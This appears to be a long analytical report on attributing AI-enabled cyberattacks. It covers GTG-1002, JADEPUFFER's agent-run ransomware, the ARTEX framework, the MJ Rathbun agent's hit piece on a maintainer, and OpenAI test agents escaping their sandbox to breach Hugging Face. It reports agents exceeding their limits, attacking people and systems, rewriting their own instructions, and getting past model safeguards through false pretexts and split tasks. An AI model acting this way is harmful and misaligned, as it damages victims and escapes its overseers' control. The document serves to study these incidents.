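The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score, accounting for about 7% of the variation. Technical skill had a similar correlation, 0.28, with the rest of the score. The median account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 and received the maximum score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues think GTG-1002 stood out because its framework let Claude chain the steps of an attack together, a behavior that has no category in MITRE's catalogue.

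Lateral movement, or moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network, was a better warning sign. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. However, the score depends partly on how the model contributed to the harm, so some of this difference may come from how the score is calculated.

The study gives good reason to doubt that technical range predicts Anthropic's risk scores. It does not show how well range predicts real damage, because Guru and colleagues did not compare their scores with victims' losses. They also treat each account as one actor, although Anthropic banned several accounts in a single case, GTG-1002.

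Their figures also help in judging whether two attacks have the same author. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, so finding this in both attacks gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, calculated as in the Mimikatz example. For lateral movement, which 6.5% of the accounts used, the ratio is about 15. Neither ratio is nearly high enough to link two attacks on its own.

In September, Anthropic went further and said that sophistication was no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation. The claim is plausible, because a lone hacktivist and a suspected state espionage team ran similar campaigns. But it is based on only a few striking cases, since the June study measured risk and did not test whether techniques can identify an attacker.

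### How other providers name misusers

Google and Microsoft had security teams and naming systems long before they had chatbots, so they use those systems to label people who misuse their AI. Google, for example, has reported misuse of its Gemini models by APT42, an Iranian group it already tracked. Microsoft gave the image sellers an ordinary Storm number.

However, readers can no longer tell from a Storm number alone whether Microsoft knows who is responsible. Microsoft uses these numbers for actors it has not identified, but now also for parts of actors it has identified. Storm-2945 is one example. Another is Storm-2754, which Microsoft (2026) uses for a sub-group of Forest Blizzard, its name for APT28.

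OpenAI has often named operations rather than groups. For example, it gave the name "Sneer Review" to a China-linked influence campaign that it reported in 2025. It has used other companies' names for known hackers. Naming an operation is more cautious than naming a group because it doesn't imply that a lasting group exists.

Anthropic has good reason to follow Gordon's advice and keep its own labels, because it sees what people do with Claude but not what happens on the victims' computers. The labels would be more useful if Anthropic gave each one a confidence level and explained how it relates to other companies' labels.

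### When the company that names the attacker made the tool

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people understand these cases. A frightening report about Claude's hacking abilities also advertises them, and may help persuade governments to regulate AI in ways that suit the company. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models "out of existence". LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had released open models.

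Blaming a powerful state also makes it easier to excuse a failure of Claude's safeguards. Anthropic calls GTG-1002 well-resourced and highly sophisticated, but the attackers got past Claude with a false story and a series of small requests. The report gives the date Anthropic detected the campaign but omits the start date, which should be in Anthropic's logs and would show how long the safeguards had failed.

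There is some evidence against the charge of exaggeration. Anthropic reported that Claude invented results and that most of the attacks failed, neither of which makes its product look good. It also corrected its web summary the day after publication. The original said the AI made thousands of requests per second, but it actually made thousands in total at the peak, often several per second. However, the error had made Claude look far more impressive than it was.

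Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish. It describes those in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel, so they cannot show how common such attacks are or which countries are behind most of them. In the same report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI labs of copying Claude's abilities by harvesting its answers. The accusation may be right, but Anthropic competes with these labs.

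The best check on Anthropic's attributions is evidence that Anthropic does not control. In the hotel Wi-Fi case, ReliaQuest had records of the redirected traffic and Microsoft had the malware, so either could have contradicted Anthropic's account of the attacks. The published case against GTG-1002 relies much more on Anthropic's own statements. An independent auditor could examine the logs, the start date and the evidence for Chinese involvement without publishing them. Such an audit would matter even more when a provider's own models cause harm without an outside attacker, because the provider then holds much of the evidence against itself. OpenAI has had to disclose harm of this kind.

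## JADEPUFFER and ARTEX: attacks carried out with AI agent tools

In the summer of 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig recorded an attack that ended with a ransom note in a wrecked database. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) calls it the first documented case of a large language model running an entire ransomware attack. Sysdig could see only what the attacker did, not what anyone had asked an AI model to do, which Anthropic could see in the GTG-1002 case.

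The attacker got in through an unpatched server that ran Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and searched it for passwords. The attacker then targeted a separate server with a production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, then deleted whole databases and left a demand for Bitcoin. The code never saved the encryption key or sent it anywhere, so paying would not have brought the records back.

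### The evidence for an agent

Sysdig named the attacker JADEPUFFER and concluded that an AI agent had carried out the attack. Part of the evidence was that throwaway commands included comments explaining the purpose of each step and which databases would give the best return. People rarely annotate commands they will use once, but language models do it by default. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, though a person could still have been asking for each piece.

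The speed of the attack makes that less likely. At one point the attacker created an administrator account that did not work. A correct 15-line fix followed 31 seconds after the failed login, which is too fast for someone to read the error, find the cause and write the code. A person using a coding assistant could have approved the fix in that time, but Sysdig captured more than 600 distinct pieces of code, and approving them one by one would have been tedious.

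The attacker also read ordinary text planted on the target and responded in a way that made sense only if the attacker had understood it. Clark reports that this happened again in sessions weeks apart. This is good evidence against a fixed script, but it doesn't rule out a human, who would also have understood the text.

The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. In that case, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. But the address is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, so the operator may have supplied it. Sysdig could not tell which happened because it never saw the agent's instructions.

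An address like this could also lead investigators to group unrelated attacks, because the same Bitcoin address in two ransom notes would normally be strong evidence of a common author. If models tend to produce this example, two strangers using similar agents could end up with the same address without choosing it.

All this is convincing evidence that an agent carried out most of the attack, but weaker evidence that no human stepped in. The agent logged in to the production database with an administrator's password, and Sysdig never saw where the password came from, which suggests human preparation. Someone may have given the agent both the password and the target. In that case, a person chose whom to attack, which is the decision that matters most for responsibility.

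### A person, a program or an event

Sysdig published only a contact email address and the addresses of a few servers for that person. Clark introduces JADEPUFFER as the operator's name but also describes JADEPUFFER as acting autonomously, which fits the agent better. A follow-up, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), refers to "the operator behind JADEPUFFER", as if the name belonged to something the operator controls.

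Within weeks, other writers were using the name JADEPUFFER to mean different things. Asokan (2026), in *Sysdig Uncovers First Known Agentic AI Run Ransomware Campaign*, called it a threat group. The Circuit, a trade magazine, described it as an autonomous hacking agent that had been "upgraded". WatchGuard, a security company, has an entry titled *JADEPUFFER* in its list of ransomware. Nobody had published evidence of a group, and the first attack used improvised scripts and the database's built-in encryption rather than a ransomware program that could have its own name.

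The meaning chosen affects what counts as the same attacker. In July, someone returned to the same Langflow server with ENCFORGE, a purpose-built ransomware program that attacks about 180 file types, including many that store AI models and training data. Clark attributes this attack to the same operator, mainly because the ransom note contained the same email address.

Sysdig had already published the email address, so anyone could have copied it, but an imitator would gain little by sending victims to someone else's inbox. Both attacks also came from the same IP address in the Netherlands, and using another attacker's server is harder than copying an email address. The same operator therefore most likely carried out both attacks, but the evidence does not show that the same AI model was used each time. A change of model would matter only if the name JADEPUFFER refers to the agent rather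 than the operator, in which case the second attack might belong to a new actor.

JADEPUFFER is best read as a provisional label for whoever was behind these two attacks. The agent was that operator's tool, and it would need its own name if anyone identified the model and software it used.

### "Agentic threat actor"

Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER an "agentic threat actor", which it defines as "an operator whose attack capability is delivered by an AI agent". By this definition, the actor is still whoever operates the agent. Sysdig had already applied the term to an attack on 29 May, which Clark describes in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*.

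In the Diamond Model, an agent that someone has sent to attack a target belongs in the capability corner, with malware and other tools. Sysdig's term suggests that the agent is the adversary, because analysts use "threat actor" for whoever is behind an attack. The law firm Mishcon de Reya mistakenly took the term to mean AI systems that can conduct attacks independently. A reader who makes the same mistake will put the agent in the adversary corner and stop looking for a person.

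Even when readers understand the definition, the category groups attackers only by the kind of tool they use. The AI Incident Database's *Agentic threat actors* page lists the category as a deployer in four incidents, including JADEPUFFER's extortion and the theft of personnel records from Taiwan's government by suspected Chinese hackers. Nothing suggests that these attackers are otherwise related.

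It is still useful to group the attacks themselves, because defenders need to know that an intruder may try hundreds of things in quick succession, correct its own mistakes and read the text it finds. The term "agent-run attack" would convey this without specifying who the operator is. It would also cover cases in which an agent attacks something that nobody told it to attack. The term "agentic threat actor" makes those cases hard to distinguish from ordinary crime committed with a new tool.

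### One tool, several attackers

The name ARTEX clearly refers to a program, and the difficulty is telling its users apart. A Chinese developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July 2026 for authorized security testing. The operator enters a target and a goal. A planning agent chooses each step, worker agents carry it out with ordinary hacking tools, and every result goes into a shared map of the target. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects it to one, such as DeepSeek or Claude.

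ARTEX's developer withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse. By then it had been copied more than 12,000 times, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026). The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that "a variety of malicious cyber actors" had used it since at least August. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, though some probably belonged to legitimate testers.

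In late September, traces of ARTEX turned up in attacks on South Korean banks. The FBI says the attackers took data on about 67,000 people from the country's financial institutions, and describes the motive as financial. CrowdStrike found infrastructure connected with the campaign, but its *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) did not name the attacker.

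The next large case was an October attack through ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other firms' computers. The attacker took over the identities of ConnectWise's cloud applications and used ARTEX to reach more than 2,250 organizations' Microsoft 365 environments. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state.

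Microsoft was well placed to judge, because it runs the service that the attacker was logging in to. The attack also resembled earlier ones by Storm-0940, which had long misused cloud applications' credentials to keep its access and collect email, according to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026). Huntress, which monitors businesses' networks, reported in *AI, Scripts, Operator* that its own telemetry was consistent with an agent's involvement, and described "scripted tooling, steered by an operator". Huntress' findings support Microsoft's account of how the attack worked, but a different operator could have steered the same tools.

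The security company Wiz then reported ARTEX attacks on other software suppliers. According to IntelFusions, Wiz found that the attacks overlapped with Storm-0940 in infrastructure, tooling and attack patterns. The infrastructure overlap is by far the best evidence of the three, since anyone with a copy of ARTEX has the tooling and would probably produce similar patterns.

On 29 October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributed another set of attacks to VAPOR PANDA, its name for a group it links to China. The campaign targeted more than 200 organizations, including foreign ministries and American defense and semiconductor companies. Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) reported that 140 organizations were compromised in 11 days.

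Much of the evidence came from a single ARTEX controller, the server from which the attackers ran their agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The controller sometimes exposed the attackers' tools, target files and agent transcripts, and CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts. The single controller and single set of target files are strong evidence that these attacks are related, but linking the controller to VAPOR PANDA takes further evidence. Bot Mutiny notes that no government or victim had been cited as confirming CrowdStrike's findings.

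CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to VAPOR PANDA only three weeks after it had left the attacker of the South Korean banks unnamed. Researchers had often treated everyone with the Winnti malware as one group, but CrowdStrike did not do this with ARTEX.

### Whether Storm-0940 is VAPOR PANDA

Microsoft's Storm-0940 and CrowdStrike's VAPOR PANDA may be the same group. The companies link both to China, and both used ARTEX in October against governments, defense companies, semiconductor firms and think tanks. IntelFusions dates Storm-0940's activity to 2021, and *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) gives the same year for VAPOR PANDA. Microsoft said it knew of no other names for Storm-0940, but it published that eight days before CrowdStrike's report.

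Most of these similarities are weak evidence that the two actors are the same. Several Chinese espionage groups could want the same secrets, and the year a group's activity is said to have started partly reflects when a company began looking. A private server that appeared in both companies' records would be much stronger evidence. Microsoft and CrowdStrike already compare their labels directly, so they could check for one. Until they publish an answer, a catalogue should keep the two actors separate and record only that both used ARTEX.

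### What a shared agent does to grouping by technique

ARTEX can also make a weak link between two attacks look strong, because one tool can leave several matching clues. Suppose 20% of attackers always use ARTEX and the rest never do. By the same calculation as for Mimikatz, finding it in both attacks gives a likelihood ratio of only 5.

Now suppose ARTEX always leaves the same five traces, such as a particular order of steps, and no other attacker leaves any of them. Each trace also has a ratio of 5. An analyst who assumes that the traces are independent will multiply the ratios and get 5⁵, or 3,125. But the five traces together prove no more than ARTEX does, because everyone who runs it leaves all five. With the earlier prior odds of 1 to 999, the difference is enormous:

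| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a common attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Five traces, wrongly treated as independent | 3,125 | 76% |
| Five traces, correctly treated as one clue | 5 | 0.5% |
| The same clue and a shared private server | 10,000 | 91% |

The last row uses the ratio of 2,000 from the earlier server example, on the assumption that the server is private and that having ARTEX does not make two attackers more likely to share a server.

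IntelFusions reports that the attacker followed a consistent sequence across the victims Wiz investigated, and that the agent was downloading the code of the victim's own web application within minutes of first contact. These regular habits may only reflect how ARTEX works, although among human hackers they would suggest a single team. The same caution applies to other shared platforms, including CyberStrikeAI. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that other Chinese-linked hackers have used that platform.

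Agents can also hide the links between attacks started by the same person, because they change their methods to suit each target. In one operation that Unit 42 investigated, the first attempts failed, so the agent surveyed ten product families for other weaknesses on its own and moved on to more promising flaws. An analyst who compared that operator's attacks by technique might put them in separate clusters.

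### What still tells operators apart

The operator's decisions are better clues than the agent's. Programs such as Claude Code and Cursor log what their users ask for. In August 2026, Cisco's security research team, Talos, published a study of attackers' AI sessions. It used logs, settings and notes that attackers had left behind to profile individual operators.

Language was often the clearest clue. One operator stole passwords and other secrets from vulnerable websites on a large scale. The operator's notes were in French, and an instruction file for the AI recorded that its user spoke French through voice input. Talos judged with medium confidence that the operator was a French speaker. Another operator, who mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines, wrote almost entirely in colloquial Turkish. Talos considered this strong evidence that the operator spoke Turkish, but was less confident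 that the person was in Turkey.

These clues are better evidence than comments in malicious code, since a model can write comments in any language. People usually give instructions in a language they find easy, but an operator who expects investigators to find the logs could write in a different language.

Standing instructions may be even more distinctive. Some operators write a file listing their preferences, tools and goals, which the AI reads at the start of every session. A Russian-speaking fraudster's file included a username in the paths to various tools. A Spanish-speaking operator gave an agent the persona of a hacker named Alex, and the name also appeared in a custom Telegram app that Talos recovered. If investigators recovered the same private instruction file from two attacks, that would be far stronger evidence of a common operator than the use of ARTEX in both. The evidence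 would be weaker if operators began selling or sharing such files.

The logs can also show how skilled the operator is, which may not be clear from the finished attack. One Portuguese-speaking user's AI ran more than 500 commands and wrote working attack code, but the user repeatedly asked how to run it. Guru and colleagues found that the number of techniques in an account is a poor indicator of how dangerous its owner is. Beginner's questions like these may be better evidence of the owner's abilities than the list of techniques.

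Operators also lie to their models, so their statements in the logs may be false. Many people in the study claimed to own their targets or to be running authorized tests, and some were probably telling the truth. Talos often could not tell whether a self-described tester had a real client or had invented one to get past the model's safeguards.

Working hours are much weaker evidence for attribution when agents run unattended. Anthropic's attribution of GTG-1002 relied partly on activity during office hours and a lull during a Chinese holiday. Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, quotes Microsoft's observation that agents can work around the clock, on weekends and on holidays. An agent's activity during a Chinese holiday is therefore hardly evidence against an operator in China. The times when a person typed new instructions would still be informative, but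 investigators need the logs to see them.

The choice of model is a poor clue to an attacker's nationality. VAPOR PANDA used DeepSeek, but so did most of the attackers whose ARTEX systems researchers have analyzed. The FBI attributes DeepSeek's popularity with these attackers to its low cost, its capabilities and its apparent lack of safeguards when a user describes the work as security testing. An attacker's habits in choosing models might be more distinctive. The operator in Unit 42's case relied mainly on one set of models and only tried out others, including Claude Code.

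If the operator pays for a model, the model's provider may have account and billing records to examine, though the problems described earlier with stolen keys and privately run models still apply.

Targets and servers still help analysts attribute an attack because a person usually chooses them. However, analysts should separate the choice of victim from the choice of entry point. An operator may tell ARTEX to attack a ministry, and the agent may decide to go through a neglected supplier portal. Analysts can then look to the choice of ministry for clues about what the operator wanted, but the portal may reflect only what the agent found.

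### More traces, but often of the tool

AI agents leave a lot of evidence that helps defenders notice an attack and reconstruct it. The FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as "forensically noisy", and Clark argues that agents make an attacker's intent easier to read because they describe their goals in their own code. But ARTEX's traffic mainly identifies the tool rather than the person using it, and the comments in JADEPUFFER's code are the model's account of events, which can be wrong. In one comment, the model wrote that the victim's data had already been backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

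Most of the traces that identify people are on the operator's side, where investigators need luck or legal powers to reach them. Talos could study only attackers who had left their logs exposed, so its cases cannot show how many operators are careless enough to be profiled this way. CrowdStrike got its transcripts because a controller was badly secured. Sysdig had no such access, and after the second attack it still could not say who JADEPUFFER was.

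Even a recovered log may cover only part of an operation. Hephaestus, a hacking framework in the Talos study, divided its work among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the whole plan. The designers did this to get past safeguards, much as GTG-1002's operators had. An investigator who finds only one agent's records may also have trouble telling what that agent's task was for.

Agents make it harder to identify an operator from the attack alone, but they can make it much easier once investigators gain access to the operator's computer or account. An agent may automatically record every instruction, failed attempt and change of plan, which human hackers seldom do. This advantage will shrink if operators learn to delete the records or secure their controllers. For now, the exposed ARTEX control panels are a promising place to look for such records.

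## MJ Rathbun: a harmful agent whose operator was unknown

In February 2026, an AI agent attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Nobody could tell whether any human had wanted the attack. JADEPUFFER's operator was also unknown, but the ransom note left little doubt about the motive.

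The dispute began on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and propose changes to each other's projects. As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take responsibility for each contribution, and Shambaugh had reserved this task for beginners. He rejected the change on 10 February.

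Within hours, the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had looked through Shambaugh's past work and searched the web for personal information. In the post, it claimed he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom", and it presented invented details as facts. The agent later apologized, but the post stayed online. Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post.

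### What outsiders could check

The account was the easiest part to check, because anyone could see its code, comments and the time of each action. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* dates the account's creation to 31 January, ten days before the dispute.

The account's owner went by MJ Rathbun. The "About" page on the agent's website, *About MJ Rathbun*, reads like a human programmer's profile. It mentions an interest in earning cryptocurrency to pay for computing but doesn't name an operator. One of Shambaugh's readers traced the profile photo to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943.

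Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, noticed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the agent's profile and concluded that it ran on OpenClaw, whose mascot is a lobster. OpenClaw is free software that turns a language model into an agent on the user's own computer. By default, the agent wakes every 30 minutes, reads a checklist and decides whether to act, according to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*. It keeps its memory in ordinary text files, including SOUL.md, which describes its personality and which the agent can edit.

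Outsiders could not identify the model. OpenClaw works with many models, and the operator later claimed to have switched between several from different companies. As Shambaugh points out, that would mean no single company could see everything the agent did. Anthropic, by contrast, could reconstruct much of GTG-1002 from its own records.

No one could trace the operator, because people can install OpenClaw without identifying themselves. Shambaugh asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if necessary, and to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and posting the same key from one of Rathbun's accounts. The operator could then show control of the account without giving a name.

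About six days after the attack, someone came forward as the operator in an anonymous post on the agent's blog. Their access to the blog is good evidence that they controlled the agent. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt.

The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs, manage its own reminders and blog about its work. When it reported comments from other people, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and said their only reaction to the criticism was to tell the agent to "act more professional". The denial includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say", which is presumably missing a "not".

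The operator then deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026). Those machines probably held the best evidence, including the operator's messages and older versions of SOUL.md. Talos had used similar records to profile attackers.

### Who or what decided on the attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator ordering or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. He divides the first possibility in two, depending on whether the operator or the agent wrote the combative parts of SOUL.md.

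| Explanation | Evidence for it | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rewrote its own instructions and then chose to attack | OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md invites the agent to edit it, and many lines read like AI writing | Dated versions of SOUL.md |
| The operator's standing instructions made an attack likely | The file includes "Don't stand down", and several lines contain human-looking mistakes | Dated versions of SOUL.md |
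| The operator ordered or approved the attack | The operator could send messages throughout and had a reason to deny it | The operator's messages to the agent |
| A human posed as an agent | People often did this elsewhere | Server logs and model providers' records |

The activity data are strong evidence against a human posing as an agent. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours into that period. The agent's research and long posts also appeared too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand.

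Skeptics had some reason to doubt that Rathbun was an AI agent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and notes that humans were clearly behind much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University estimate that put the human share at 54%. If 54% is the starting probability that a human was posing as Rathbun, lowering it to Shambaugh's 5% requires evidence about 22 times as likely to come from an agent as from a human. Rathbun's 59 hours of activity without a night's sleep could plausibly be evidence that strong.

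But the same data barely help to show whether the operator ordered the attack. An agent can work for 59 hours with or without a one-line order in the eighth hour, so the likelihood ratio between an ordered and an unordered attack is close to 1. The style and speed of the post barely help either, because an agent would write quickly and sound like an AI in both cases.

The remaining evidence is thin. The agent apologized and attacked nobody else, which does not look like trolling, and the operator had little reason to expect the post to become famous. But the operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and gave what Shambaugh calls a half-hearted apology. The agent said its operator gave it guidance only after the incident, but it also claimed to have deployed itself. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody could know the agent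 was autonomous without seeing the prompt. He was right that this evidence was missing, and Shambaugh's own estimate implies a one-in-four chance that the agent did not act alone.

In a passage quoted on Hacker News, a discussion site, the operator could not say which model had introduced or changed the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" in SOUL.md, and guessed that the agent had picked up changes from Moltbook. But the free speech line misspells "amendment" as "ammendment", a mistake far more typical of people than of language models, so the operator probably wrote at least that line, although the agent could have copied it from someone else.

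Outside influence was possible. Willison describes how Moltbook had agents fetch instructions from the site every four hours and follow them. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* quotes a warning from researchers at Palo Alto Networks that harmful text can enter an agent's long-term memory in harmless-looking pieces and take effect much later. It is less clear how often agents substantially rewrite themselves. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, another OpenClaw user found that an agent had added only a short section to the standard file.

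The published SOUL.md contains no instruction to attack anyone. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions not to let humans or AI intimidate it, but also not to be "an asshole". An attack on a critic was a foreseeable, though far from inevitable, result of such a file.

Shambaugh thinks the explanation matters little, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous whether or not a human orders it. That is reasonable as a warning, but the remedy depends on the explanation. If the operator ordered the attack, it was ordinary harassment with a new tool. If the agent rewrote its own personality, OpenClaw's designers share responsibility for letting it do so. The operator is responsible in both cases because, by their own account, they let the agent publish about real people without review and told it not to ask before responding.

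### What a persona name identifies

People used the name "MJ Rathbun" for a GitHub account, a set of text files and whichever model was running at the time. The agent also used the name for its operator, writing that "MJ" had deployed it and given it guidance. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists both "MJ Rathbun" and "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun" as deployers. The first listing reifies the persona by treating it as a party that deployed itself.

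A persona name identifies, at most, a public identity that someone keeps using. When the operator switched models, the name stayed the same even if the behavior changed. If the operator had opened ten accounts under different names, Shambaugh would have appeared to have ten critics. Someone could also copy the text files to start a second agent with the same personality and memories, whose later experiences would differ from those of the first.

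The name does not guarantee that the same person is in control. Platformer reports that the security company Wiz found 1.5 million Moltbook authentication tokens exposed in a database. These tokens work like passwords, so anyone with an agent's token could have posted under its name.

Technical identifiers can be just as ambiguous. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes a model's hash, a short code calculated from its files, as a "partial identifier" because all agents that run the same release share it. A hash could help analysts group incidents by model, but it could not distinguish Rathbun from a stranger's agent running the same release, and it would have changed whenever the operator switched models.

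"MJ Rathbun" works best as a provisional label for the agent that used one GitHub account in early 2026. Evidence about the agent's model, instructions and operator should be dated and kept separate, because any of the three could change while the name stayed the same.

### Identifiers that lead to a person

Several researchers want agents to carry identifiers that lead to someone accountable. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that connect an action to the agent, its user, its developer and its deployer. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as the model of aircraft. They think identifiers are most justified for AI systems that could have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting real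 people.

In Shambaugh's case, GitHub could have required an identifier before accepting code from an agent. The issuer of the identifier would have checked who the operator was and kept the name private. After the attack, Shambaugh could have reported the identifier, and the issuer could have contacted the operator or suspended the agent within hours, without waiting for the operator to confess voluntarily. Finding out whether the operator ordered the attack would still have required the deleted messages.

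Existing login systems do only part of this. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper by Chan and colleagues, gives the example of OAuth tokens, which let a program act on a user's account without the password. These tokens cannot link an agent's activity across services, or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. AI Frontiers adds that identifiers must work for agents that split, merge or exist for only 20 milliseconds, which would require a record of each agent's ancestry.

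Privacy is a serious objection. A public register of operators would expose people to harassment over what their agents do, even when they didn't intend it. Some people on Hacker News sympathized with Rathbun's operator for this reason, while others saw anonymity as a way to avoid responsibility. AI Frontiers proposes tying agents to humans while limiting what data anyone collects and who may use it. This is better than a public register, but the issuer would still hold a valuable list of names. Chan and colleagues also warn that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users, or steal the identifiers. A stolen identifier would point to the wrong person, as stolen API keys did in the GTG-50029 case.

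Evasion is harder to prevent. A program can already declare what it is in a "User-Agent" header, a line of text sent to each website, but its operator can change the text. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over how Perplexity's shopping agent identified itself. National Law Review cites the case in arguing for common standards. A verified identifier would be harder to fake, but an operator could leave it out and let the agent pose as a human. To prevent that, GitHub would have to require every human contributor to prove their identity, which would end anonymous contributions by people who have done nothing wrong.

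Some schemes already exist, but not all of them identify a person. In a blockchain registry of agents, one record from April 2026, available through QuickNode, describes an agent with the persona of Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, and lists its owner only as a wallet address. Such a record can show who holds a cryptographic key, but someone still has to connect the key to a name.

US Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. Paubox's *Senate bill would create FTC vetted registry for AI agent providers* reports that the bill would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity. Independent bodies certified by the Federal Trade Commission would vet the providers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the bill, S. 5051, would have NIST, the US standards agency, identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity,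 registration and actions. The rules would fit companies that sell agents to the public better than hobbyists who run free software at home.

Identifiers would probably help most with careless operators. An operator who wanted an agent to contribute to matplotlib would have a reason to register it and could then receive a complaint the same day, but one planning to harass a maintainer would use an unregistered agent or a stolen identifier. An agent acting from inside a laboratory might also lack an identifier if its developers never expected it to reach the outside world.

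## The Hugging Face intrusion: an attacker unidentified for five days

In July 2026, AI agents operating from inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Unlike MJ Rathbun's operator, who knew whose agent it was, OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. During the test, the agents escaped the environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. They attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July and reached private datasets, private code and the credentials (passwords and keys) for several internal services.

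| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Locks out the remaining agents | Does not know about the attack |
| 16 | Announces the attack and says it has told law enforcement | Has not connected it with its own tests |
| 17 | Hears from OpenAI, one of its customers | Asks whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | Has named no suspect | Receives an alert about agents in its own network |
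| 20 | Finds that OpenAI's evidence matches its own | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 | Its chief executive sees no malicious intent by OpenAI | Announces that its models did it |

### What the logs revealed and what people assumed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system". The company had recorded more than 17,000 events from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The attacker sent commands through ordinary public websites, and the software seemed to be based on a security research tool.

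These clues were good evidence of an agent but weak evidence of who was operating it, since criminals use security research tools too. Hugging Face did not know which model was involved and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model without restrictions. The operator was OpenAI, which was running its own models with their safeguards deliberately reduced. Hugging Face's list did not include that possibility, and the ARCANE formula has a similar limitation because its candidates are restricted to known actors.

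Hugging Face also had trouble using AI models to analyze the logs. The first ones it tried refused because the logs were full of attack code. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days.

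While the attacker was unidentified, reporters mostly assumed that people were behind the intrusion. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) referred to "the attacker's agents" on 20 July, and eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* described "attackers" who stole credentials. Hugging Face also wrote of an "adversary". The assumption was reasonable, because people had chosen the targets in earlier cases such as GTG-1002. It also followed the first axiom of the Diamond Model, that every intrusion has an adversary with a goal.

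### How OpenAI recognized its own agents

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company found the connection to Hugging Face while investigating a 19 July alert about unusual activity in its own research network. Nothing about the alert pointed to Hugging Face. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced.

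Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. It also told OpenAI that it had found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

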